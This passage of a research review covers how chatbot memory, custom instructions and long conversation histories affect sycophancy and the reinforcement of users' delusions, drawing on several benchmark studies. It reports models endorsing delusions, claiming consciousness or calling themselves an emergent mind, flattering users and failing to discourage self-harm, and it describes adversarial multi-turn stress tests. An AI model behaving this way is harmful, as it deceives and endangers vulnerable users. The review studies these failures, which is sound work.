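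Some of the effect of the chat histories did not depend on information about the user. As a control, the researchers filled the input with an equal amount of unrelated, machine-written conversation about facts and writing, and sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. The Llama numbers are less reliable because the researchers had to exclude 55% of the synthetic contexts and 38% of the real ones, after the model responded to them with gibberish.

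A separate test covered political topics such as immigration and taxes. Having the student's history didn't generally bring the explanations of GPT 4.1 Mini or Claude closer to the student's views, but it did when the model could guess those views correctly. A model may therefore need little information about someone to be sycophantic about their behavior, but it must know their political views to adapt to them.

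The study has clear limits. The students asked ordinary questions, and a conflict over a vegan dinner is very different from a delusion. The researchers also had to create the profiles themselves, because companies don't offer their apps' memory features through the API.

### What changes when the profile fits the question

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a larger experiment with more controls at Meta. Their test set, SycoDrift, has 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with one particular invented person. They tested 14 models under 13 conditions that differed only in the text before the message. A language model judged whether each reply agreed with a claim it should have corrected.

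| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| That person's profile | +6.97 |
| That person's profile, then 32,000 tokens of their chats | +3.53 |
| That person's profile, then 32,000 tokens of technical questions and answers | +2.42 |
| 32,000 tokens with personal chats, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another person's profile | Little change |
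| 32,000 tokens of technical questions and answers, no profile | −1.45 |

The other person's profile had the same form as the matching profile but the wrong content, and it had little effect. The large effect of the matching profile therefore can't come just from having a profile in the input. The technical conversation, about mathematics, science and coding, tested whether a long input alone makes models more agreeable, and it made them slightly less agreeable. The synthetic chats in the student study raised sycophancy in some models, so the effect of unrelated text probably depends on the text and the model.

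The personal chats increased agreement even when they belonged to someone else. Reading anyone's personal conversation may make a model more accommodating, which would also fit Lu and colleagues' finding that emotional conversations move models away from their normal assistant character.

The profile had less effect when it was farther from the reply. After the technical conversation, adding the profile made a difference of 3.87 points (2.42 − (−1.45)), a little over half of the original 6.97. After the person's own chats, it added only 1.82 points, perhaps because the chats already contained much of the same information.

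If a product places stored memories at the start of a conversation, their influence should be strongest in the first replies and weaken later. Misbehavior caused by a safeguard that weakens over a long conversation should follow the opposite pattern. A product that looks up memories again for every message wouldn't necessarily show this decline in their influence.

The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. On average, the user's attitude made a bigger difference than the profile. Without any added context, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from people who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from people who seemed open to it. The profile's effect was about the same when more was at stake for the user (6.99 points, against 6.94 when less was at stake).

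Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the experiment a stress test. Every message targeted the person described in the matching profile, whereas a real account holds many memories unrelated to the question. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many bad replies memory causes in actual use.

### Separating misuse of memory from useful personalization

If a model has stored that a user is vegetarian, a recipe without meat is a good reply. A reply that agrees with stored information is a failure only if the question calls for something else. To separate the two cases, Bhattacharjee and colleagues label each claim in advance, for example as invalid or contested. Xiang and colleagues use three tasks in which a memory shouldn't determine the answer and two in which the model should pick the current preference and use it. In the first group, for example, a model comparing laptops shouldn't rank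 the user's favorite above one with better specifications.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division. It tests 18 models on 500 cases, each with a list of 4 to 16 memories and a new question. In 200 cases, the question needs an objective answer, but the memories contain a belief or an identity that invites agreement. Another 200 test for leakage, in which a memory from one area of life intrudes on another, as when a reply to a medical question brings up the user's schooling. In the last 100, a good answer requires the memories.

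The researchers had each model answer each question of the first two kinds three times and counted a failure if any reply was bad, so the headline rates are higher than the chance of a bad reply on one try.

| Model | Sycophancy, one reply | Sycophancy, any of three | Leakage, any of three | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36.0% | 59.0% | 4.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.0% | 87.5% | 18.0% | 2.0% |
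| GPT-4o | 69.5% | 88.0% | 13.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.5% | 100.0% | 59.5% | 4.0% |
| Median of 18 models | about 87% | 97.8% | 53.0% | 16.5% |

Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program that varied memories and questions until several models failed, then kept the cases that also made other models fail. Because the benchmark contains only these known weak spots, its failure rates don't mean that memory spoils nearly every reply.

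The researchers ran two controls to measure how much the memories contributed to the failures. When they paired 50 of the sycophancy questions with memories from another case, failure rates fell from between 59% and 100%, depending on the model, to between 6% and 42%. When they removed the memories for five models, about 30% of the questions still produced a failure. The judge had access to the user's beliefs even when the model did not, so it may have counted some accidental agreement as sycophancy.

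The researchers also put some of the questions at the end of conversations with three to five user messages. Failure rates stayed close to those for questions asked on their own, so memory can produce these failures at the first message.

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) study a wider problem they call over-personalization. Their 1,700 test items, based on long dialogues of 20 users, cover three faults: bringing up personal details that don't belong in the answer, giving nearly the same answer to different questions, and sycophancy. Some of the sycophancy items test whether the chatbot pretends to remember things the user never told it.

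One study compared six models with and without four kinds of memory system. Adding memory lowered a model's overall quality score by 26.2% to 61.1%, relative to its score without memory. These percentages are not failure rates, and sycophancy makes up only a third of the score, so the separate results are more useful here. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 out of 100 for resisting false factual claims, and with memory it scored between 37.8 and 44.4.

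Hu and colleagues found two likely reasons for the bad replies. The memory systems returned notes even when none was relevant to the question. The models also gave the memories more than twice as much attention as they gave the question, after correcting for length. As with fading instructions, this doesn't prove that the high share of attention caused the bad replies.

The team also ran LoCoMo, an existing memory test, to check how well the systems recalled useful information. With GPT-4o-mini, MemOS scored 77.92 out of 100 and Mem0 only 6.10, yet both lowered the over-personalization score by almost half. A system that recalls useful information poorly can apparently still distract the model with irrelevant memories.

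Leaving out more memories reduces sycophancy, but it also makes models fail to use helpful memories more often. In one test, Pulipaka and colleagues supplied only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. At the strictest setting, average sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, while failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Losing helpful memories could be dangerous for someone like Michael Lines, since a careful reply to a grandiose message may depend on remembering the user's diagnosis. OpenAI's safety summaries are also based on the idea that a careful reply may depend on remembered context.

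### What OpenAI reported about memory and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the few company statements on whether memory contributes to sycophancy. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others.

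OpenAI gave the most detail about user feedback. It had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and these can favor agreeable replies. It also wrote that it had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory "broadly increases it".

This is compatible with the experiments, in which memory had a large effect in some models and almost none in others. But OpenAI published no numbers and didn't describe the cases, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly it investigated. ChatGPT had also begun to draw on past chats in April 2025. If a user's chatbot changed late that month, the new model and the broader memory are both possible causes, and they could have reinforced each other.

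### Custom instructions and pasted personas

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the episode, that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference". Custom instructions let users change that default. Unlike memories, they are requests, which a chatbot is normally supposed to follow. "Be direct. Don't lecture me." is a reasonable request, but it becomes a problem if the model takes it as a reason not to suggest seeing a doctor.

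Some custom instructions force a chatbot to either disobey them or make a claim about itself that it can't support. For example, a user might write, "You are Solara. You woke up in March. Never deny that you are conscious." Because custom instructions apply to every chat, the persona is present from the first message, and deleting the chat where the user first met Solara doesn't remove it.

The same text can also reach the model without this setting. The participant described by Moore and colleagues who pasted a ritual text from chat to chat was in effect maintaining a memory by hand. In the formula, such a text can arrive in three places:

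| How the persona text arrives | Part of the input | How to get rid of it |
|---|---|---|
| The user saves it as a custom instruction | C | Edit the instructions |
| The product saves it as a memory | M | Delete the memory, and possibly the chats it came from |
| The user pastes it into a new chat | x, then H | Start a new chat and don't paste it |

Turning off memory would not have stopped this participant's persona from coming back. Pasted text also sits right before the next reply, where a profile had its largest effect in the Meta experiment. The comparison is loose, however, because a profile describes the user and a persona text describes the chatbot.

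There is little controlled evidence on custom instructions. The experiments above vary profiles, memories and chat histories, but none adds or removes a user's own custom instructions while keeping the rest of the input fixed. The closest results come from instructions that researchers wrote. Pulipaka and colleagues kept the memories the same and changed only the guidance on using them. A prompt to personalize every reply and a prompt to ignore memories by default produced opposite extremes in the trade-off between useful recall and misuse. Lu and colleagues also found that models playing characters far from the normal assistant gave harmful replies more often.

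These results make it plausible that a custom instruction could cause harm, but they don't measure how often one does. Researchers used system prompts, while a product may place custom instructions elsewhere in the input or add its own rules around them. Comparing real users with and without a given instruction wouldn't isolate its effect, because someone who tells a chatbot never to question their visions probably also sends it different messages than other people do.

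To separate the effects of memory and custom instructions, a tester needs to try four settings many times each on a copy of the affected account: neither, only memory, only the instructions, and both. Switching all personalization on and off together can't separate them. The setting with both is needed because the two can depend on each other. For example, a false memory about a poisoned meal may do little without an instruction to "always trust what you know about me", which itself does nothing in an account without memories. Turning off either one would then make the problem disappear, so a tester who turned off only one might wrongly blame it alone.

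## Experiments that vary the length of the conversation

To test whether a chatbot gets worse as a conversation gets longer, researchers have to vary the length while changing as little else as possible. They mostly either replay recorded conversations or run live dialogues, in which a simulated user answers each of the tested model's replies.

In a replay experiment, researchers give every tested model the same recorded conversation. In one invented example, a user believes that a radio host is speaking to them personally. The chatbot agrees at message 40, and at message 299 the user asks whether to drive to the studio. Each tested model receives all 299 messages, with the chatbot's earlier replies presented as the model's own. The researchers can then remove the first 200 messages, ask again and compare the replies. Because the earlier replies are fixed, a replay can't show whether a model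 would have objected sooner, such as at message 4.

In a live dialogue, the model's replies can influence the simulated user, who may drop an idea and be talking about something else by message 299. This is closer to real use, but two models compared at the same point in the conversation are answering different messages after different histories.

Some researchers choose a middle way. They write all the user's messages in advance and send them in order, whatever the model replies.

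| Design | User's messages | Chatbot's earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The same for every model | The same for every model, usually from another chatbot |
| Fixed script | The same for every model | The tested model's own |
| Live dialogue | Depend on the model's replies | The tested model's own |

Early tests used short conversations. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), the user first voices delusional ideas at turns 4 to 6 and holds them firmly by turns 7 to 9. *AI Induced Psychosis* describes Spiral-Bench, a live test from 2025 in which the model Kimi K2 plays an overeager "seeker" who eventually rants about delusional beliefs. Real delusional spirals can take weeks, so later experiments use longer conversation histories.

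### Replaying the chats of 18 users

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, returned to the logs of people who had experienced delusional spirals and turned them into a test for other models:

1. They split the conversations into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages.
2. They looked for 16 chatbot behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion, and picked windows in which the original chatbot often showed one of them. A model helped select windows that made sense without the rest of the chat.
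3. Eight team members read the candidates and kept up to 50 windows per behavior. This produced 589 different histories from 18 users. Some histories served for several behaviors, which made 677 test cases with 12,591 messages in all.
4. At each user message in a window, the tested model received the recorded conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. For the next user message, the researchers went back to the recording, so the new reply never became part of the history.

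GPT-5.1 then judged each reply. It gave a score r from 0 to 10 for how clearly the reply showed the behavior, and the reply counted as a match if r reached a cutoff of 5, 7 or 9, depending on the behavior. A model's result for behavior a is:

S(a) = Σ s(a, h, u) / Σ U(h)

Here s is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, h is a history, u is a user message in it, and U(h) is the number of user messages tested in that history. The sums run over all histories for the behavior. If a window has ten user messages and four of the replies match, it adds 4 to the numerator and 10 to the denominator.

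For the 16 behaviors tested here, the judge, GPT-5.1, agreed with the human majority on 79.8% of labels (kappa .509), so about one label in five differs from the human judgment. Moore and colleagues give the judge's accuracy as 77.9% and its kappa as .566, but those are Gemini 3 Flash's results from the earlier log study.

The models varied widely, as these examples show:

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm | Discourages violence |
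|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 7.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% | 20.6% |

Each column uses windows chosen because the original chatbot showed that behavior, so these are not rates for ordinary chats. Larger models, newer models, and models that reason before they answer were not reliably better.

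### More messages in front of the same window

The researchers tested the effect of conversation length on one model, GPT-5.4. They kept the same windows and put up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each one. With 350 added messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. At the test's average message length, 350 messages are roughly 50,000 words.

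The 11-point increase is more informative than the two percentages because the score covers every reply in the window. The user had expressed suicidal thoughts earlier in the history, but some of the replies answer messages about something else, and it may be reasonable for those replies not to repeat the advice to get help.

The self-harm result is also based on just 40 windows from six users, and some of those are missing from the comparisons that include more earlier messages. A window that begins at message 100 can't have 350 earlier messages, so the researchers left it out of that comparison but kept it in the baseline. The remaining windows come from late in very long chats and may simply be harder. Moore and colleagues also charted results for a constant set of windows for delusional replies and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm.

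A longer history usually also contains more bad replies by the original chatbot, which the tested model may imitate. To separate this from depth, the researchers fitted a regression for each group of behaviors:

y = α + β₁ × (N / 100) + β₂ × (p / 0.1) + error

In this equation, y is 1 if the new reply shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that showed the behavior. β₁ estimates the effect of 100 more messages when p stays the same.

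| Group of behaviors | Effect of 100 more messages |
|---|---|
| Relationship, such as romantic interest | About +6 percentage points |
| Delusional, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience | About +4 percentage points |
| Discouraging harm | About −4 percentage points |
| Sycophancy, such as praise or attributing grand significance | No clear effect |
| Facilitating harm | No clear effect |

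The missing effect on facilitating harm is only weak evidence that longer histories don't increase it, because GPT-5.4 did this in fewer than 1% of its replies and a small increase would be hard to detect. But GPT-5.4 scored about 21% on sycophancy with the standard windows, which left plenty of room for an increase. In this model, longer histories seem to have made romantic and delusional replies more common, but not sycophantic ones.

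### Safe replies over 51 turns

Salmani and Lewis ran longer live dialogues between an adversarial simulated user and three open-weight models. They define a reply's depth as the number of messages before it, so the chatbot's first reply is at depth 1, its sixth at depth 11 and its 51st at depth 101. The table shows the share of replies judged safe.

| Model | Prompt | Depth 1 | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
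|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1 | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1 | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2 | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% at depth 101. But the experiment covers only two prompts, and a single automated judge, Llama Guard 4, labeled all the replies without a human check. Salmani and Lewis note that an increasingly adversarial conversation may also influence such a judge.

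Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the decline had happened by the sixth reply, so a six-turn test would have found most of the problem in these models. A one-turn test would have missed nearly all of it. The later decline was slower but still substantial. For example, Gemma's safe replies to the first prompt fell by more than half between the sixth reply and the 51st.

The results apply to users who keep pressing for something harmful, which people in a delusional spiral usually don't do. All three models are also small by current standards. Salmani and Lewis do not attribute the decline to length alone, because the user's messages and the model's replies also accumulated as the conversation grew.

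### Models that become safer with more history

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) replayed the same conversation history to different models in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, and it made some models worse and others better. The history came from a conversation with GPT-5 Instant in which one of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man. Over 116 turns by the researchers' count, or about 30,000 tokens, Lee came to believe that the world is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot called itself Anima, claimed to be conscious and was helping him keep a log of evidence.

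The researchers tested five models with no conversation history, with the first 50 turns, or with all 116. They then sent one of 12 test messages, in which Lee proposed, for example, to stop his psychiatric medication or cut off his family. Human raters scored every reply from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviors, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as referring Lee to outside help. The risk score is the average of the four risky-behavior ratings, and the safety score is the average of the four protective ones.

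| Model and score | No history | 50 turns | 116 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 0.77 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o, safety | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, safety | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, safety | 1.71 | 2.71 | about 2.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier, rising from 0.90 without history to 2.08 with the full history. Grok 4.1 Fast started at 1.65 without history, and its increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The safety gains of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant.

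When Lee asked for ways to test the simulation, GPT-5.2 without history rejected the idea but still suggested some perceptual tests. After 50 turns, it refused to design any, saying that his interpretations were becoming fixed and could put him at risk. The earlier messages had changed what the request meant. Given the same earlier messages, GPT-4o instead adopted Lee's vocabulary. When asked about its consciousness, GPT-4o denied having any without history but called itself "an emergent mind" after 116 turns.

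Claude Opus 4.5 often stopped the shared story, took responsibility for replies that GPT-5 had written, and urged Lee to contact someone he knew or a crisis line. But the longest history still affected it. In one reply after 116 turns, it tried to stop Lee from recruiting followers but also assured him, "The ledger is real. Our resonance is real."

Nicholls and colleagues collected one reply for each combination of model, history and test message. When they generated five more replies for two combinations, the results were largely consistent. But the statistical tests are based on only 12 messages to one fictional user. The averages at 116 turns also appear to include three extra test messages used only at that length, so small differences from the 50-turn scores mean little.

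#### Why GPT-5.2 improved and GPT-5.4 got worse

GPT-5.2 became safer with more history in the experiment with Lee, while GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company, became less safe in DelusionEval. The different starting points may explain part of this contrast. In the Lee experiment, the shortest input was a single message, and all of GPT-5.2's improvement came within the first 50 turns. In DelusionEval, the windows already included up to 20 messages of a troubled conversation before the researchers added more.

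Both results could therefore describe parts of one curve. The early messages show that the user is unwell, which helps a model that responds to such signs. Later messages add less new information about the user but more examples of a chatbot going along with the delusion. Researchers could check this by testing the same model on the same conversations with many different amounts of history, from none to several hundred messages.

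Other explanations are possible. The test messages to Lee's chatbot were written to be alarming, whereas DelusionEval uses whatever the real users wrote next. The two teams also measured different behaviors.

#### Fifteen models and a 30-day script

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent each of 15 models a fixed script of 30 messages, one a day. On day 1, a stressed remote worker asks whether companies track his data. On day 3, he can't sleep because he keeps thinking someone is watching him through his devices. By day 10, he is asking whether a coordinated effort could be targeting people like him to change their thoughts, and his later messages become psychotic.

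Four trained psychology students rated how each model described the user's state. The table shows the first day on which a model clearly treated that state as a possible mental health problem.

| First day | Models |
|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 7 to 14 | GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.1 Thinking |
| 21 to 26 | Claude Opus 3, Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
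| Never | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Eleven of the 15 models gave more appropriate replies late in the conversation than at the beginning, but the user had also become more obviously ill. Claude Opus 4.1's replies changed abruptly on day 21. The previous 20 days of conversation may have caused the change, or the day 21 message might have produced the same reply in a new chat. The researchers could find out by sending each day's message in a new chat.

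The four models that never mentioned a possible illness still changed their replies as the user's state worsened. Over the days, they explained less about technology and offered more emotional support.

Sterna and colleagues consider Claude Haiku 4.5's advice to step away from the chatbot premature, because the model was already giving it by day 3, when the user was sleepless and worried about privacy. The two GPT-5.1 models eventually described the illness consistently, but they never advised him to take a break from talking to them, even though the chatbot had become part of his delusion.

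Each model had only one conversation, so the exact days could differ on a second run. The user's script is also fixed, so the user carries on as if nothing had happened after a model tells them to see a doctor. Using the same script makes the models comparable, but it removes any benefit that good advice on day 3 might have had by day 20.

### Whether length or content causes the change

Comparing conversations of equal length can show the effect of content alone. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) created 30 simulated users, based on features of 40 reported cases, and had them talk live with six models for 16 turns. Each user had two versions with the same level of distress, but only one had a delusion, such as the belief that the chatbot was a god. In the last four turns, the user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intent to harm themselves or others.

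The researchers measured how often a model directed the user to professional or other support at least once during those four turns. When the user was delusional as well as distressed, rather than only distressed, the rate fell from 66% to 22% for OLMo-3-7B and from 37% to 11% for Qwen3-30B. Llama 3.1 8B also directed delusional users to support less often, while GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B did so more often. All the conversations were equally long, so length does not explain these differences.

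Claude Haiku 4.5 directed 67% of delusional users to support at the first turn with mild distress, and nearly all of them by turn 8. OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B stayed close to zero throughout. When the researchers asked the models to assess the distress before replying, each nearly always rated it correctly in both versions, so a failure to notice distress does not explain the two models' low rates.

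Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the harm builds up as a model accepts one delusional premise after another. In the delusional conversations, longer runs of accepted premises correlated with fewer interventions (r = −0.44), while in the distress-only conversations they correlated with slightly more (r = +0.26). This fits the idea that a model follows the pattern of its own earlier replies. But weaker models may both accept more premises and intervene less, which could produce a negative correlation even if accepting premises does not itself reduce interventions.

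The researchers also varied how long the user stayed in each stage of distress, which had no detectable effect on average. But the most dangerous stage began at turn 13 in all three schedules, so the comparison tested the pace of the decline, not the length of the conversation.

#### Long conversations about something else

In the SycoDrift experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 32,000 tokens of technical conversation did not make model behavior worse. The history of Lee's delusion, which was about as long, nearly tripled GPT-4o's risk score. The two experiments used different models and measures, but together they suggest that content matters more than the number of tokens, at least up to this length.

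The synthetic chats in the study by Jain and colleagues are an exception, because they made some models more sycophantic. Nicholls and colleagues think that the harm in their experiment required both a delusional story and enough text to establish it. This is an inference, because they did not test a long, ordinary conversation.

The best evidence for an effect of length itself is DelusionEval's regression, in which depth still mattered after the control for earlier bad replies. But the control has three gaps:

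- It uses the share of earlier replies that showed the behavior, not their number. At a share of 30%, a history with 10 chatbot replies contains 3 bad examples, and one with 60 replies contains 18. If models respond to the number of examples, the regression would count this as an effect of depth.
- It covers only the chatbot's replies. A longer history also contains more of the user's own delusional messages, and these could influence the model too.
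- The judge's labels contain errors. Controlling for an imprecise measure removes only part of its influence, and what remains can look like an effect of depth.

A direct test would place three versions of the preceding 350 messages before the same window of conversation. The first would use the real messages. The second would use ordinary messages of the same total length, perhaps from the user's chats about recipes. The third would keep the user's real messages but replace the chatbot's bad answers with sensible ones. If the ordinary messages did as much harm as the real ones, length would be the cause. If the third version did no harm, the likely cause would be the chatbot's earlier replies, and if it still did harm, the likely cause would be the user's messages.

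Whether length or content is the main cause affects which precautions would help users. If length were the main cause, anyone working on a long coding project would be at risk, and starting a new chat every evening would help everyone. If content is the main cause, limiting the number of messages would interrupt many harmless conversations and do little for someone who pastes the same delusional text into every new chat.

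### What replays leave out

In a replay, the tested model continues a conversation that another chatbot wrote. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this may put the model in a situation it would never have reached by itself. GPT-5.4 might have objected so early that a romantic or delusional exchange never developed, in which case the replay exaggerates the danger. A replay can also understate it, because a model may depart more easily from another chatbot's style than from its own.

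Nicholls and colleagues point out that inherited conversations occur in practice. A user can continue an old chat after the company has updated the model, and ChatGPT may switch models when someone reaches a usage limit. A replay is a realistic test of what happens next in those cases.

DelusionEval also has no memory system. Its models received no stored memories or custom instructions, although the original chatbots may have had both. This may partly explain why GPT-4o behaved better in the replay than the chatbots had in the original chats. The models in the depth experiment, however, received all 350 added messages in full. A real product might have cut or summarized these messages, because at roughly 50,000 words they would not fit in the context windows listed earlier for free and Plus users of ChatGPT's instant models.

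Eighteen users are too few to represent everyone who might be harmed, and they contributed unevenly, from 3 to 99 windows each. When the researchers left out one user at a time, the main differences between models stayed in the same direction. They report this check for model size and release date but not for depth, where a few people with very long conversations could strongly affect the results.

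The team also replaced people's names with invented ones to protect their privacy, which sometimes put a full name and a professional title in the middle of an intimate chat. This might lead a model to treat the chat as a test and behave more carefully.

Consumer apps can also differ from the API that most of these experiments used. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two directly in 56 conversations of 20 turns.

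Live dialogue avoids giving a model a history it didn't write, but it lets conversations diverge again. Aquilina and colleagues suggest freezing a conversation at a chosen point and generating alternative replies from there. To test the effect of length, researchers could have each model talk live with the same simulated user for several hundred turns, save its history at turns 10, 100 and 300, and send an identical message many times from each saved point. Each model would then be continuing its own words, and the new message would be the same at every depth.

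## Why short tests in a fresh session find nothing

Many people who read that a chatbot encouraged someone's delusion open a new chat, type something similar and look at the answer. This test takes ten minutes, and the answer is usually sensible. But a sensible answer in a new chat doesn't show that the report was exaggerated or that the company has since fixed the problem.

In an invented example, a man with bipolar disorder reports that his chatbot encouraged him to stay off lithium, his medication. A tester types, "Should I stop taking lithium?", and the chatbot replies that nobody should do so without talking to a doctor. The man and the tester can both be right because, in the notation of the earlier formula, the tester sampled from p(reply | S, x), while the man's reply came from p(reply | S, M, C, H, x).

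### What the tester left out

The man's message came after 600 others. The chatbot had praised his insights in many of its earlier replies, and a model tends to continue the pattern of its own replies. His account also held a stored memory that he "has moved beyond psychiatry" and the custom instruction "No medical disclaimers". The tester's chat had none of the earlier messages, the stored memory or the custom instruction.

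The message was different too. After three weeks of these conversations, the man no longer asked whether to stop. He wrote, "Day four without it and the signal is finally clear. How do I keep it this way?" A tester who hasn't been through those three weeks is unlikely to think of this message. Copying it from the report would improve the test, but nothing in a new chat would show what "it" refers to.

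The tester may also have unknowingly used a different product. A test through the API may bypass some of the app's layers, such as its filters. Even in the same app, the company may have replaced the model since the man's conversation. And one good answer is weak evidence of how often bad ones occur.

### The arithmetic of fifty clean tests

Suppose that 0.1% of a chatbot's replies are harmful in fresh chats, and that the rate rises to 2% after the first 200 replies of a conversation. These numbers are invented. A careful tester opens 50 new chats and collects three replies in each, 150 in all. The chance that none of them is harmful is:

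(1 − 0.001)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.86

So the tester finds nothing 86% of the time. A user who continues one conversation for 400 replies gets 200 at the low rate and 200 at the high one. The chance of at least one harmful reply is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ × 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.986

This user is almost certain (98.6%) to receive a harmful reply and will receive about four on average.

The tester can still calculate the highest rate of harmful replies in fresh chats, q, that is compatible with 150 clean replies. At the usual 95% confidence level, (1 − q)¹⁵⁰ = 0.05, so q is about 2%. (A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of replies.) That is a weak assurance, since someone who gets 300 replies a day would receive about six harmful ones at that rate. This limit also applies only to fresh chats. The test would give the same result whether the rate after 200 replies was 2% or 50%.

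More tests of the same kind only improve the estimate for fresh chats. If 0.1% of replies are harmful, a tester would need about 3,000 replies, or 1,000 chats, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The tester would have the same chance with 150 replies taken from after the 200th reply in long conversations.

The calculation treats replies as independent, which they are not. If the three replies in a chat always turn out alike, the tester effectively has 50 observations, and the upper limit rises to about 6%. Long conversations may also differ in how often they produce harmful replies. Suppose 20% of the later replies are harmful in one conversation in ten and none are in the other nine, which still averages 2%. A 400-reply conversation then contains a harmful reply only 26% of the time, so a tester who works through one long conversation will still probably find nothing.

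Settings matter as well. At a temperature of 0, sending the same message 50 times amounts to little more than sending it once.

### The ChatGPT app compared with the API

Researchers usually test through the API because they can automate it. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues checked whether this gives the same results as the ChatGPT app. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, 14 per model through the app and 14 per model through the API. The opening messages came from Spiral-Bench and covered conspiracy theories, signs of mania or psychosis, and speculative ideas. Kimi K2 played the user, as it does in Spiral-Bench. For the app tests, research assistants copied each message into ChatGPT by hand.

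Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviors (sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcing delusions) and four protective ones (pushback, de-escalation, redirection and referral to help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. A behavior's score is its total strength per reply, averaged over the 20 turns and then over the 14 conversations.

| Average score per reply | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
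|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All protective behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better. A test through the API can therefore exaggerate a problem as well as hide it. The result for GPT-4o is fairly reliable. For GPT-5, the difference in harmful behavior is smaller than the statistical uncertainty, and the difference in protective behavior could also be due to chance because there were so few conversations.

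A shorter test would have missed changes in the models' behavior over the 20 turns. In the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 reinforced delusions to a similar degree for the first few turns and diverged sharply in the second half. GPT-4o referred the user to help most often around turn 4 and less often after that, whereas GPT-5's referrals started low and peaked near the end. A tester who stopped at turn 4 could have judged GPT-4o safer on this point. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o had recommended professional help early on, but "suddenly after around turn 7 it switched and started to escalate rapidly".

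GPT-4o was safer in the app than through the API at first, but this advantage also disappeared, and by about turn 15 it reinforced delusions and escalated equally in both. Whatever made the app safer seems to have worked mainly in the early turns, which are the ones most people test.

The opening message also made a difference. In the app, GPT-4o showed more harmful than protective behavior in all five conversations that began with a conspiracy theory. It showed more protective than harmful behavior in three of the five that began with signs of mania or psychosis. Five conversations of each kind is a very small sample, but a tester who types an obvious crisis message may be choosing a case the chatbot handles comparatively well.

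Kirgis and colleagues can't say what caused the differences between the app and the API. OpenAI described the API versions the researchers tested as matching the models in ChatGPT, but the system prompt, safety filters or further training could still have differed. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and there was no indication that the API did the same. Some replies recorded as GPT-4o's in the app may therefore have come from another model.

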